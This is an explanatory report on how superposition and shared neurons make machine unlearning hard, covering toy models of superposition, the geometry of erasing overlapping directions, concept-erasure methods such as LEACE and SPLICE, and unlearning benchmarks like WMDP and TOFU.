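# Superposition and unlearning without feature disentanglement

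## Shared neurons and two meanings of forgetting

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove part of what a trained neural network has learned without training a new network from scratch. Developers want it for privacy, when a person asks a company to delete their data, for copyright, and for safety, since a model without useful knowledge about building a pathogen cannot help anyone build one. Unlearning is difficult because a network does not store each piece of knowledge in a separate place.

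A developer might want a language model trained on English Wikipedia to lose its knowledge of biology but keep its knowledge of medicine. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) studied nearly this case in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They sorted the articles by topic, marked biology (about 3.7 per cent of the training text) as the part to forget, and separately monitored the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and earth science. A passage on how the influenza virus enters a cell counts as biology, and a passage on a drug that blocks its entry counts as medicine, but a model that predicts the second passage well will use much of what it learned from the first. Some of the same neurons are active on both passages, so turning those neurons down removes some of the medicine along with the biology.

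Removing biology articles from the training data does not cleanly separate biology from other subjects either. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried two filters on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only the articles classified as biology, which left in the biology contained in medical articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, so a model trained on the rest loses medical knowledge too. Part of the overlap is therefore in the subjects themselves, and the rest comes from how networks store what they learn.

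### Neurons, weights and directions

A neural network is made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies several input numbers by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum to produce its activation. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the activations of the layer before it. The models that Wybitul and colleagues trained are tiny by current standards, with 16 layers and 254 million parameters, which are the weights and other numbers adjusted during training. Activations change with every input, but weights stay fixed after training, so any information about biology that a model retains between uses must be stored in its weights.

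Training sets those weights. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly it did: it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and the training program moves each weight a small step the other way:

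new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

Training on billions of tokens produces a model that predicts well, but nobody assigns particular weights to particular subjects. If a weight helps predict both articles on viruses and articles on vaccines, training on either kind of article adjusts it.

A few neurons each represent one thing, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. Researchers therefore talk about features and directions instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is about biology". (Elhage and colleagues considered three stricter definitions and were not fully satisfied with any of them.) A direction is a pattern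 of activity across many neurons that represents one feature. If a layer has 1,024 activations, they define a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and more of the biology feature moves that point further along the biology direction. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as though gender had its own direction.

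Two features can share neurons without their directions overlapping. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Biology raises both by 1, while football raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the two patterns, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so an editor can remove everything along the biology pattern without changing football. Setting either neuron to zero, by contrast, would damage both subjects.

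With a third subject, at least one pair of directions must overlap, because two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. An edit along one direction in that pair also affects the other. Storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions is called superposition. Networks can do this largely because most features are absent from most inputs.

Entanglement is a broader term than superposition. Wybitul and colleagues use it for the degree to which the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept share representations, processing pathways or parameters in a network. Superposition can entangle two subjects, but so can a feature that both subjects use. Biology and medicine, for example, can both use the feature "this text mentions a virus", and extra capacity in the network would not remove that overlap. Disentanglement means separating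 the shared structure so that each feature can change alone. It is explicit when researchers identify the features first, and implicit when training produces the separation without researchers aiming for it.

### What unlearning does to the weights

Most unlearning methods start with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. In privacy work, the forget set is a subset of the training data, such as one person's records. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) explains that in safety work, the forget set is a curated sample that represents a whole capability and need not match any particular part of the training data.

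One simple method runs training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set. It moves the weights so as to minimise

−(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retain set)

and the minus sign means that worse predictions on biology count as progress. Suppose that one neuron is active on text about viruses and on text about vaccines, and that a weight carries its activity towards the word "infection". The forget term lowers that weight, and "infection" becomes less likely after both kinds of text. The retain term pushes back, but only on behalf of what the retain set contains. In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues the unlearning methods never saw the medical articles, so nothing in the objective protected medicine directly.

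This loss of retained knowledge is called collateral damage. Researchers usually report it as a trade-off, measuring how much the loss on the retain set rises for a given rise in the loss on the forget set. The score on the forget set means little by itself, because a method that wrecks the whole model will also "forget" perfectly.

### Hidden or gone

Suppose a model no longer gives the biology answers and its medical knowledge is intact. In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) ask whether the network has forgotten the biology or merely hidden it. Behavioural unlearning means changing a model so that its outputs no longer show the knowledge, whatever remains inside. Removal means changing a model so that the knowledge is no longer in its weights and takes about as much work to regain as to learn afresh.

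Other papers make similar but slightly different distinctions. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by their designers' intent into "removal-intended" and "suppression-intended" unlearning, but warns that many methods of the first kind may in practice behave like the second. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) defines removal more strictly. There, removal applies to specific pieces of training data and typically means training a new model on a dataset without them, because nobody can find and delete a fact in a network's parameters the way one deletes a row in a database.

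Researchers usually compare an unlearned model with an oracle model, which is retrained from scratch without the forget data and so represents true forgetting. Let q be the oracle model's output probabilities. Ren and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as finding, among all the output probabilities p that a method can reach, the p that minimizes D(p, q), where D is some measure of the distance between the two.

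This definition compares only outputs, so a model could meet it perfectly and still have all the forget material in its weights. Lee and colleagues built models that come close to this. They started with a model that knew the material and trained it to copy an oracle's outputs until the two agreed almost exactly. The trained model then relearned the material much faster than the oracle learned it.

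They exposed the difference with a relearning test, which trains the unlearned model further on the forget set to see how fast the knowledge returns. The speed depends on the training settings, so Lee and colleagues ran the test at several step sizes and reported the fastest recovery. Shilov and colleagues measured how many tokens of training the model needed to relearn. After they applied RMU, a widely used method that pushes a model's activations on forget texts towards a random direction, the model needed about 13 million tokens of biology to get back to the level of an ordinary model. A model that had trained without the biology articles needed about 85 million. By that measure, RMU had hidden a good deal more knowledge than it had removed. The test gives a number rather than a yes or no, which suits the definition, since "about as much as to learn afresh" is a matter of degree.

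The oracle is not a perfect standard. Training one is often too expensive for the largest models, which is why the cleanest experiments use small ones. The oracle also depends on what counts as forget data, so the weak and strict filters on Wikipedia lead to two different oracles for "no biology". Bogen and colleagues add that even an oracle may produce information that was not in its training data, such as a particular phone number, by drawing on what it has learned about phone numbers in general. A model can therefore output information after its removal, and it can also retain information that it doesn't output.

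Researchers can also examine a model's activations without retraining the model. They train a probe, which is a small separate predictor, to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the input concerned biology. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but a probe may fail only because it is too simple. Shi and colleagues warn that a low score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent.

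The usual metric for such detectors is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random input with the property higher than a random input without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

### WMDP and TOFU

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is one of two benchmarks that recur throughout this research. It measures hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a somewhat smaller version, with about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing a manual, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that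 leads up to the dangerous material, is close to it or forms one component of it. A good unlearning method should lower accuracy on WMDP, ideally to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, without changing scores on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. A low WMDP score by itself is evidence only about the model's behaviour.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, measures whether a model can lose facts about particular people. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a model on all 200 authors, then used an unlearning method to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can't have learned about them from other data, so an oracle is easy to make by training the same starting model on only the remaining authors. Maini and colleagues compared the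 unlearned model with that oracle. They also tested whether unlearning had damaged knowledge increasingly distant from the target, starting with the other invented authors, then real authors, then general facts about the world.

### Three views and four questions

Researchers hold three views about how to make a network forget when its knowledge overlaps in this way. One is that they must first separate the features, because editing one feature will otherwise affect others that share the same structure. Another is that they can change what a model does without separating anything, since a network can stop outputting one concept while still outputting a neighbouring one. The third is that lasting removal requires rebuilding the network or keeping the knowledge separate during training.

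These views differ on whether the overlap itself causes the collateral damage, whether a fact is gone from a model's weights when the model stops producing it, and whether it helps to know where in the network a fact is stored. They also differ on how much forgetting each purpose needs, from a privacy request to a bioweapons safeguard.

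## Why networks store more concepts than they have neurons

Language models can answer questions about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens of text, and there are presumably more such people than a model has neurons. A network could ignore most of them, but it would then predict badly whenever one came up. Elhage and colleagues asked when training would instead lead a network to represent the extra features, even though they would overlap somewhat. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so the researchers built networks small enough for them to choose the features.

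### The toy model

The input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, meaning the feature is absent, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden activations, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h and Wᵢ (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results), adds a constant bᵢ called the bias, and applies the ReLU. If feature j is present, the reading for feature i also includes Wᵢ · Wⱼ times the value of feature j. This unwanted contribution is called interference, and it is zero only if the two directions are at right angles.

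Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ that stands for how much it matters to the task:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The sum runs over all features and all inputs. Without the ReLU, it comes down to roughly two competing penalties:

Σ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term is large when the network leaves features out. The second term runs over pairs of different features and is large when their directions overlap. The best compromise is always to give each of the m most important features its own dimension and drop the rest, no matter how rare the features are.

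The ReLU changes the second penalty. When only feature i is present, at full strength, its overlap with feature j adds Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)² to the loss. With no bias, this term is zero whenever the dot product is negative. Two features can therefore point away from each other without increasing the loss, as long as they don't occur together.

### Two features on one axis

The smallest example has two features and one hidden activation. The first feature has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. The network then decodes the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

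| Features present | h | Reading of first | Reading of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the ReLU changes the false reading of −1 for the other to 0. When both are present at full strength, they cancel, and the network outputs 0 for both. At unequal strengths, say 0.9 and 0.4, the network outputs 0.5 for the stronger feature and 0 for the weaker one.

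Shi and colleagues calculate when sharing reduces the average error. Suppose each of two features is on with probability p, independently of the other, and otherwise off. A network that stores only the first feature and always outputs zero for the second makes an error of 1 whenever the second is on, so its average error is p. A network that stores both makes an error of 1 on each feature when both are on, so its average error is 2p². Sharing therefore gives a lower average error whenever p is below one half. When p is 0.1, for example, sharing reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02, and when p is 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.0002.

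When features are rare, interference adds little loss compared with dropping a feature, because the loss from dropping a feature shrinks in proportion to p, while the loss from collisions shrinks in proportion to p². The ReLU is also necessary. A linear readout would give −1 for the first feature every time the second appeared alone, and those errors become rare no faster than the features do. The best linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, whatever the value of p.

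### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the same trade-off produces different arrangements depending on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features of differing importance and two hidden activations, and made the features progressively rarer. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four as two opposite pairs, one pair on each axis, and dropped only the least important. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. In a larger network, with 20 features and five hidden activations, the sharing began among the less important features and gradually spread to the most important.

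The simplest shape beyond a pair is a triangle, with three directions 120 degrees apart. Any two of them have a dot product of −½, so a single feature at full strength gives readings of 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If two features are active at full strength, each reads as ½. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel completely, so no decoder could distinguish that input from an empty one.

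In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by +0.31, which the ReLU doesn't remove because it is positive. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example in which two neighbouring concepts are present together and the first reads as 1.31 instead of 1. The trained networks limited such errors with a slightly negative bias, which removes small false readings, and with longer directions, which make up for what the bias subtracts from true readings.

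These errors matter less as inputs with several features become rarer. With five independent features that are each present in 10% of inputs, about 20% of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one. That share falls to about 2% if each feature is present in only 1% of inputs.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the basic results. The Redwood team found that the conditions for superposition changed a good deal with the activation function. The neat geometry may not carry over to real networks, and Elhage and colleagues suspected it was partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

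The experiments with correlated features are probably more relevant to unlearning. Features that always occurred together tended to get directions at right angles if there was room. With less room they ended up side by side, and with less still they merged into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other. If real networks follow the same pattern, biology and medicine, which appear in many of the same texts, would have separate directions if there was room and would otherwise merge. The biology direction would also overlap with the directions of unrelated subjects.

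### Room in high dimensions

Real layers have many more dimensions than the two in the drawings, so they have far more room for features. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d small terms. About half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1/√d in size. In 1,024 dimensions that is about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 88 degrees.

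Large overlaps are extremely unlikely. The chance that two random directions in d dimensions overlap by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−dε²/2). For an overlap of 0.2 in 1,024 dimensions, this bound is about one in 400 million. One could therefore pick 25,000 directions at random and expect fewer than one pair to overlap by more than 0.2. In 2,048 dimensions, one could pick 700 million. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width of the layer, although at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another.

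Small overlaps between features add up when many features are present at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to recover every feature to within ε when at most k are present. If every overlap is below ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. Since a typical overlap in a layer of width d is 1/√d, the required width grows with the square of k. The total number of features, m, has much less effect, because a width proportional to k² log m is enough. They also proved that no arrangement of features can work with a much smaller width.

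A more powerful decoder would need a width of only about k log(m/k), but it would have to solve an optimisation problem for each input. A neuron in the next layer can only compute a weighted sum, add a bias and apply an activation function, and Garg and colleagues show that the bias and activation function barely raise the limit.

They also show that overlapping directions need not interfere. In their example, the directions that store "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the network reads "cat" along a different direction, perpendicular to "happy", and recovers both features perfectly. The direction for reading a feature only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that store the others.

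Computing with stored features takes more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof about fixed-depth networks that must be able to compute any ordering of a set of simple logical combinations, such as "feature 3 and feature 8 are both present". The width these networks need grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of combinations, while the width needed just to store the answers grows with the logarithm of that number.

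### Mixed neurons without superposition

The hidden activations in the basic toy model aren't neurons in the usual sense, since they have no activation function of their own and one could rotate them without changing the output. Elhage and colleagues also trained a model with a ReLU on its hidden layer to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When the features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As they became rarer, some neurons began to represent several, and when each feature was present one time in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

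Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. In the earlier example, biology and football shared two neurons even though their directions were at right angles. Training has some tendency to align features with individual neurons because an activation function acts on each neuron separately, but this tendency is weak when features rarely occur together.

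A neuron can also end up representing several features by chance. Shi and colleagues describe networks that had enough neurons to give each feature its own, but in which several features happened to start out on the same neuron. Noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activity, then kept them there.

A neuron may also look mixed because of the calculation it takes part in. A small network can multiply x and y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and its neurons will then respond to x + y or to x − y. A researcher who varied one input at a time would conclude that each neuron responds to two unrelated things, although the problem has only two dimensions and no features need to overlap. A neuron may also track a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. To someone who had never heard of entropy, a neuron that tracked it would seem to respond to heat and, for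 no obvious reason, to gases mixing. A network that memorises arbitrary data might use something like a binary code, with no meaningful features.

Researchers often label a neuron by the inputs that activate it most, but these are weak evidence of what it represents. According to Shi and colleagues, the top examples for random directions in a language model show coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

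The cause matters to anyone editing the network, because no rotation can give each feature its own axis when there are more features than dimensions.

### Evidence from real networks

Some of the clearest polysemantic neurons are in image models, where one neuron may respond to both poetry and dice. Researchers traced circuits (groups of connected neurons that perform a task together) in the image classifier InceptionV1 and found clean curve detectors in its early layers and more polysemantic neurons in its later ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that the toy model predicts this, because later layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears, which are rarer than edges.

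For language models, the main evidence comes from dictionary learning. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary with many more entries than the layer has dimensions. If the layer holds more features than dimensions, the entries should pick out individual features, and many of them do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) mentions an entry for words beginning with "w" in the small model Pythia-70M and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning up the bridge entry makes Claude write about the bridge, so that direction affects the output.

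But researchers choose the size of a dictionary in advance, so it isn't a count of the features in a model. A sparse autoencoder's high test scores aren't conclusive either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had hardly moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well on several tests as fully trained ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the study that found the bridge feature, credits the toy models only with showing that superposition occurs in some situations.

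The way loss falls as models get wider is also evidence for superposition. If a network represents nearly all of its features, the average squared overlap between their directions is about 1/m for a layer of width m, and a toy model predicts that loss falls at the same rate. Shi and colleagues report that loss in open language models fell in inverse proportion to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. But they treated tokens as the features and examined only the output layer, so their result is only weak evidence about the intermediate layers.

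Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, found that some overlaps recur across models, which suggests that these are not accidents of training. In dictionaries for GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M, they looked for pairs of features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. Pushing the activations along one feature's direction made words associated with the other feature more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap.

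They then collected text that activated the same overlapping features in both small models and added it before prompts to much larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, text chosen to interfere with location features brought location words into the top 30 predictions 28.2 per cent of the time, compared with 24.5 per cent for random text. For science words the figures were 48.2 and 42.2 per cent. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct the science text did no better than random text, and transfer was weak for several other types of feature.

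These effects are real but small, and some of the pairs that look unrelated may be somewhat related. Gong and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini a high-overlap pair and a low-overlap pair, matched for how similar their descriptions were, and asked which was more closely related. It picked the high-overlap pair 64.3 per cent of the time.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, got what looks like the opposite result. When two layers both hold features in superposition, the weights between them include interference connections, which exist only because the features share directions and do nothing useful. The researchers trained a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starts. The useful connections agreed between the two runs, but the interference connections didn't. Earlier comparisons of two one-layer language models had shown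 a similar pattern. The paper presents all these results as preliminary.

The two findings may be compatible. The features in that toy network were independent of one another, whereas in real text certain topics tend to occur together, and any model trained on that text sees the same pattern. In the original toy models, correlations between features strongly influenced which ones shared space, so different language models trained on similar text could develop some of the same overlaps.

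### Features that are not straight directions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. One reason for caution is that it treats each feature as a direction. The survey by Lee and colleagues distinguishes the strong claim that networks represent all of their features this way from the weak claim that they represent some of them this way.

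The strong claim has clear counterexamples. GPT-2-Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and several models arrange the numbers they use for addition in a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but finds abundant evidence that straight directions approximate some features well. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes activations as sums of nearly perpendicular shapes, only some of which are straight. Curved features don't reduce the crowding, because a circle takes up two dimensions and a direction takes up only one.

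The weak claim is hard to refute, because when a feature looks nonlinear, researchers may have chosen the wrong feature. In a network that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Linear probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent.

GPT-J and OLMo 7B have linear representations of relations that appear often in text, such as the one between a country and its capital. Researchers who tested these models found none for less common relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. Someone trying to delete a rare fact by erasing its direction may therefore not find that direction.

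## What happens when one of two overlapping concepts is removed

Deleting the direction for an unwanted concept can also remove part of a neighbouring concept. How much of the neighbouring concept remains depends on the kind of edit and the angle between the two directions. For linear edits, this amount can be calculated exactly from the geometry.

### Switching off a neuron

Some unlearning methods switch off whole neurons. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) mentions DEPN, which picks neurons by a score for how much they contribute to private information, and Selective Pruning, which picks them by their relative importance to the unwanted skill.

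Setting a neuron to zero deletes one entry from every feature's direction. In the earlier example with two neurons, biology was (1, 1) and football was (1, −1). Without the first neuron, they become (0, 1) and (0, −1). The edit removes only half of biology's squared length, and it removes half of football's too. Their directions were at right angles and are now opposite, which entangles what remains of the two features. A text about both subjects in equal measure would produce no activity, because the two cancel.

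To delete biology completely, the editor would have to switch off every neuron where biology's direction has a nonzero entry. If that is 50 of 1,000 neurons, a typical unrelated feature loses 5 per cent of its squared length. Choosing different neurons can't avoid this loss for every feature, because there are too many features for each to have its own neuron, as *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) also notes.

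### Removing a single direction

Let u be the direction to keep and v the direction to remove, both of length 1. Their dot product r is the cosine of the angle between them. The simplest edit subtracts whatever part of the activations x lies along v:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

This is an orthogonal projection. It turns v into zero and u into u − rv, which has squared length

(u − rv) · (u − rv) = 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r²

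| r | Angle | Squared length of u left | Length of u left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 0 |

The sign of r makes no difference, so removing one of two opposite features deletes both. A later neuron that reads along u also receives 1 − r² instead of 1. Samanta and colleagues, who state the formula, caution that it describes the edited direction and does not predict how much worse the model's outputs become. The drop in output quality depends on the later layers, and Wybitul and colleagues measured it in language models.

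The projection damages the neighbour because it removes all activity along v, whatever its source. If an input contains an amount a of u and an amount b of v, the activity along v is b + ra. Only b came from the unwanted concept, so the projection also removes ra, which came from the neighbour.

With more than two features, the damage depends on how they all overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to that plane. Removing rock also removes a quarter of the squared length of both paper and scissors, but leaves heads and tails unchanged. Removing heads also deletes tails, but leaves rock, paper and scissors unchanged.

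Ivanov and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why features share space. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, and a larger network could separate them. The days of the week share a space because the model must represent how they relate. The projection formula gives the same loss in both cases, but separating the days would destroy useful structure.

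### Keeping the neighbour exactly

An editor could instead look for a linear map P that deletes v and leaves u unchanged, so that Pv = 0 and Pu = u. Samanta and colleagues prove that such a map exists unless u and v lie on one line, but that it must lengthen some inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − r²).

1. Split u into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it: u = rv + √(1 − r²) s, where s has length 1 and is perpendicular to v.
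2. Apply P to both sides. Because P is linear, Pu = rPv + √(1 − r²) Ps.
3. Substitute Pu = u and Pv = 0. This leaves u = √(1 − r²) Ps, so Ps = u/√(1 − r²).
4. Compare lengths. The input s has length 1, and the output Ps has length 1/√(1 − r²).

The factor is 1.15 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 7.1 when r is 0.99. If r is 1, u and v are the same direction, so P would have to map it both to itself and to zero, which no linear map can do. The same contradiction arises when r is −1.

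One map that achieves the smallest possible factor, and leaves everything perpendicular to both u and v alone, is

x′ = x − [(v − ru) · x / (1 − r²)] v

For an input au + bv, the bracket equals b, so the edit subtracts only bv, the unwanted concept's contribution. This works because the edit measures the input along v − ru, which is perpendicular to u. When u and v point in nearly the same direction, v − ru is short, and dividing by 1 − r² magnifies anything else in the input that has a component along v − ru.

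For example, when r = 0.99, a third concept might have a component of 0.1 along s and otherwise be perpendicular to both u and v. Before the edit, this concept adds a false reading of 0.014 to a neuron that reads along u. The edit preserves u perfectly but raises the false reading to 0.71, so the unrelated concept now looks a lot like u.

Settling for an approximate result helps only somewhat. Suppose the edit moves u by at most δ, leaves at most a length ε of v and lengthens no input by more than a factor K. The same argument then gives

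δ + |r|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − r²)

With r = 0.9 and no amplification (K = 1), deleting v completely moves u by at least 0.56 of its length. Allowing amplification by a factor of two lowers this minimum to 0.13, and leaving half of v in place without amplification lowers it to 0.11.

### Near and distant neighbours

A layer may store thousands of other features, and an edit along v affects almost all of them a little. The following estimate, calculated for this report, assumes that feature directions are random. If v is the first coordinate axis, the share of squared length that a bystander feature loses, r², is the square of its first coordinate. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and for a random direction each square has the same average, so the mean loss per bystander is 1/d. In a layer with 1,024 dimensions, this is about 0.1 per cent.

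This result doesn't depend on the number of stored features, although the total loss does. In 1,024 dimensions, 100,000 random bystanders together lose about 98 features' worth of squared length, but a text that contains 50 of those features loses only about 0.05 of one feature's worth. A single neighbour with r = 0.9 loses 0.81, as much as 830 random bystanders together. An editor should therefore worry much more about a few closely aligned concepts than about the number of concepts in the layer.

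Arranging the directions better would hardly reduce their mean squared overlap. For n directions in d dimensions, it is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), which is close to 1/d when n is much larger than d. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) compared the vectors that represent tokens in the output layers of four families of open language models and found that the vectors' mean squared overlap also fell roughly in proportion to 1/d.

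A subject as broad as biology probably involves many directions. Removing k perpendicular directions from a d-dimensional space raises the mean loss to k/d. If 100 directions are removed from 1,024 dimensions, each unrelated concept with a random direction loses about 10 per cent, which is no longer negligible.

The directions in a trained network are also structured rather than random. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks that compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Under tight compression, related words formed clusters, because overlap between words that occur together can help the network. For instance, the presence of "December" contributes to the reading for "Christmas". Deleting "December" would remove that contribution even if the edit left the direction for "Christmas" unchanged.

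### What LEACE guarantees

In practice, an editor rarely knows v and has to estimate it from examples with and without the concept. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which computes an edit from such examples. After the edit, no linear predictor (a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant) can detect the concept better than a constant guess.

Belrose and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds exactly when the examples with the concept and those without it have the same average activations. Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average score over a group is the score it would give to the group's average activations, so both groups get the same average score. Scores still vary from example to example, but the usual loss functions are convex, which means the loss at an average score is never more than the average loss. Giving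 every example the average score therefore does at least as well.

For a concept that is either present or absent, let c be the difference between the two group averages and μ the average over all examples. The edit is then

x′ = x − [a · (x − μ)] c

Any a with a · c = 1 makes the two group averages equal. LEACE uses the a for which the bracket varies least across the examples, which minimizes the average squared change to the activations. Like the map that kept u exactly, LEACE measures along one direction and subtracts along another. It deletes only one dimension, or at most k − 1 for a concept with k categories.

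A small average change can still ruin a particular task, and LEACE does not account for which tasks matter. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a program that screens job applications. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so erasing gender from the program's activations can also make it worse at recognising professions.

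Holstege and colleagues propose an alternative, SPLICE, which deletes the concept and exactly preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task. This amounts to requiring Pv = 0 and Pu = u, where u is now the direction associated with the task. SPLICE therefore fails if the two directions coincide, and the amplification bound applies to it too.

SPLICE and LEACE delete the same direction, so SPLICE keeps no linear information that LEACE loses. A linear classifier retrained on either output makes the same predictions if it is trained without a penalty on weight size. The difference between the methods matters when the later weights stay fixed, as they usually do when someone edits a language model, because those weights were trained with the task information in its original place.

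### Concepts that occur together

Even when two concepts have clearly different directions, erasing one can conflict with detecting the other if they are statistically associated. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) considers the task of detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays while hiding the presence of a chest tube. In the paper's hospital data, 88 per cent of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without.

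A linear score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the others. LEACE makes these averages equal. If the score still separates collapsed from normal lungs by 1 within each group, the scores of all images with a tube must fall by 0.77 relative to the rest.

| Image | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 1 | 0.23 |
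| Collapsed lung, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| No collapsed lung, tube | 0 | −0.77 |
| No collapsed lung, no tube | 0 | 0 |

After the edit, a collapsed lung with a tube scores only slightly higher than a normal lung without one. The edit also fails to hide the tube from anyone who knows the diagnosis, since images with the same diagnosis still score differently with and without a tube.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If the task and the concept are associated, a linear edit that hides the concept across all examples must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept detectable among examples with the same task label. Their variant of LEACE hides the tube within each diagnosis, but not in the data as a whole. The same problem would arise in erasing "this text mentions a virus" while keeping "this text is about medicine", because the two often go together.

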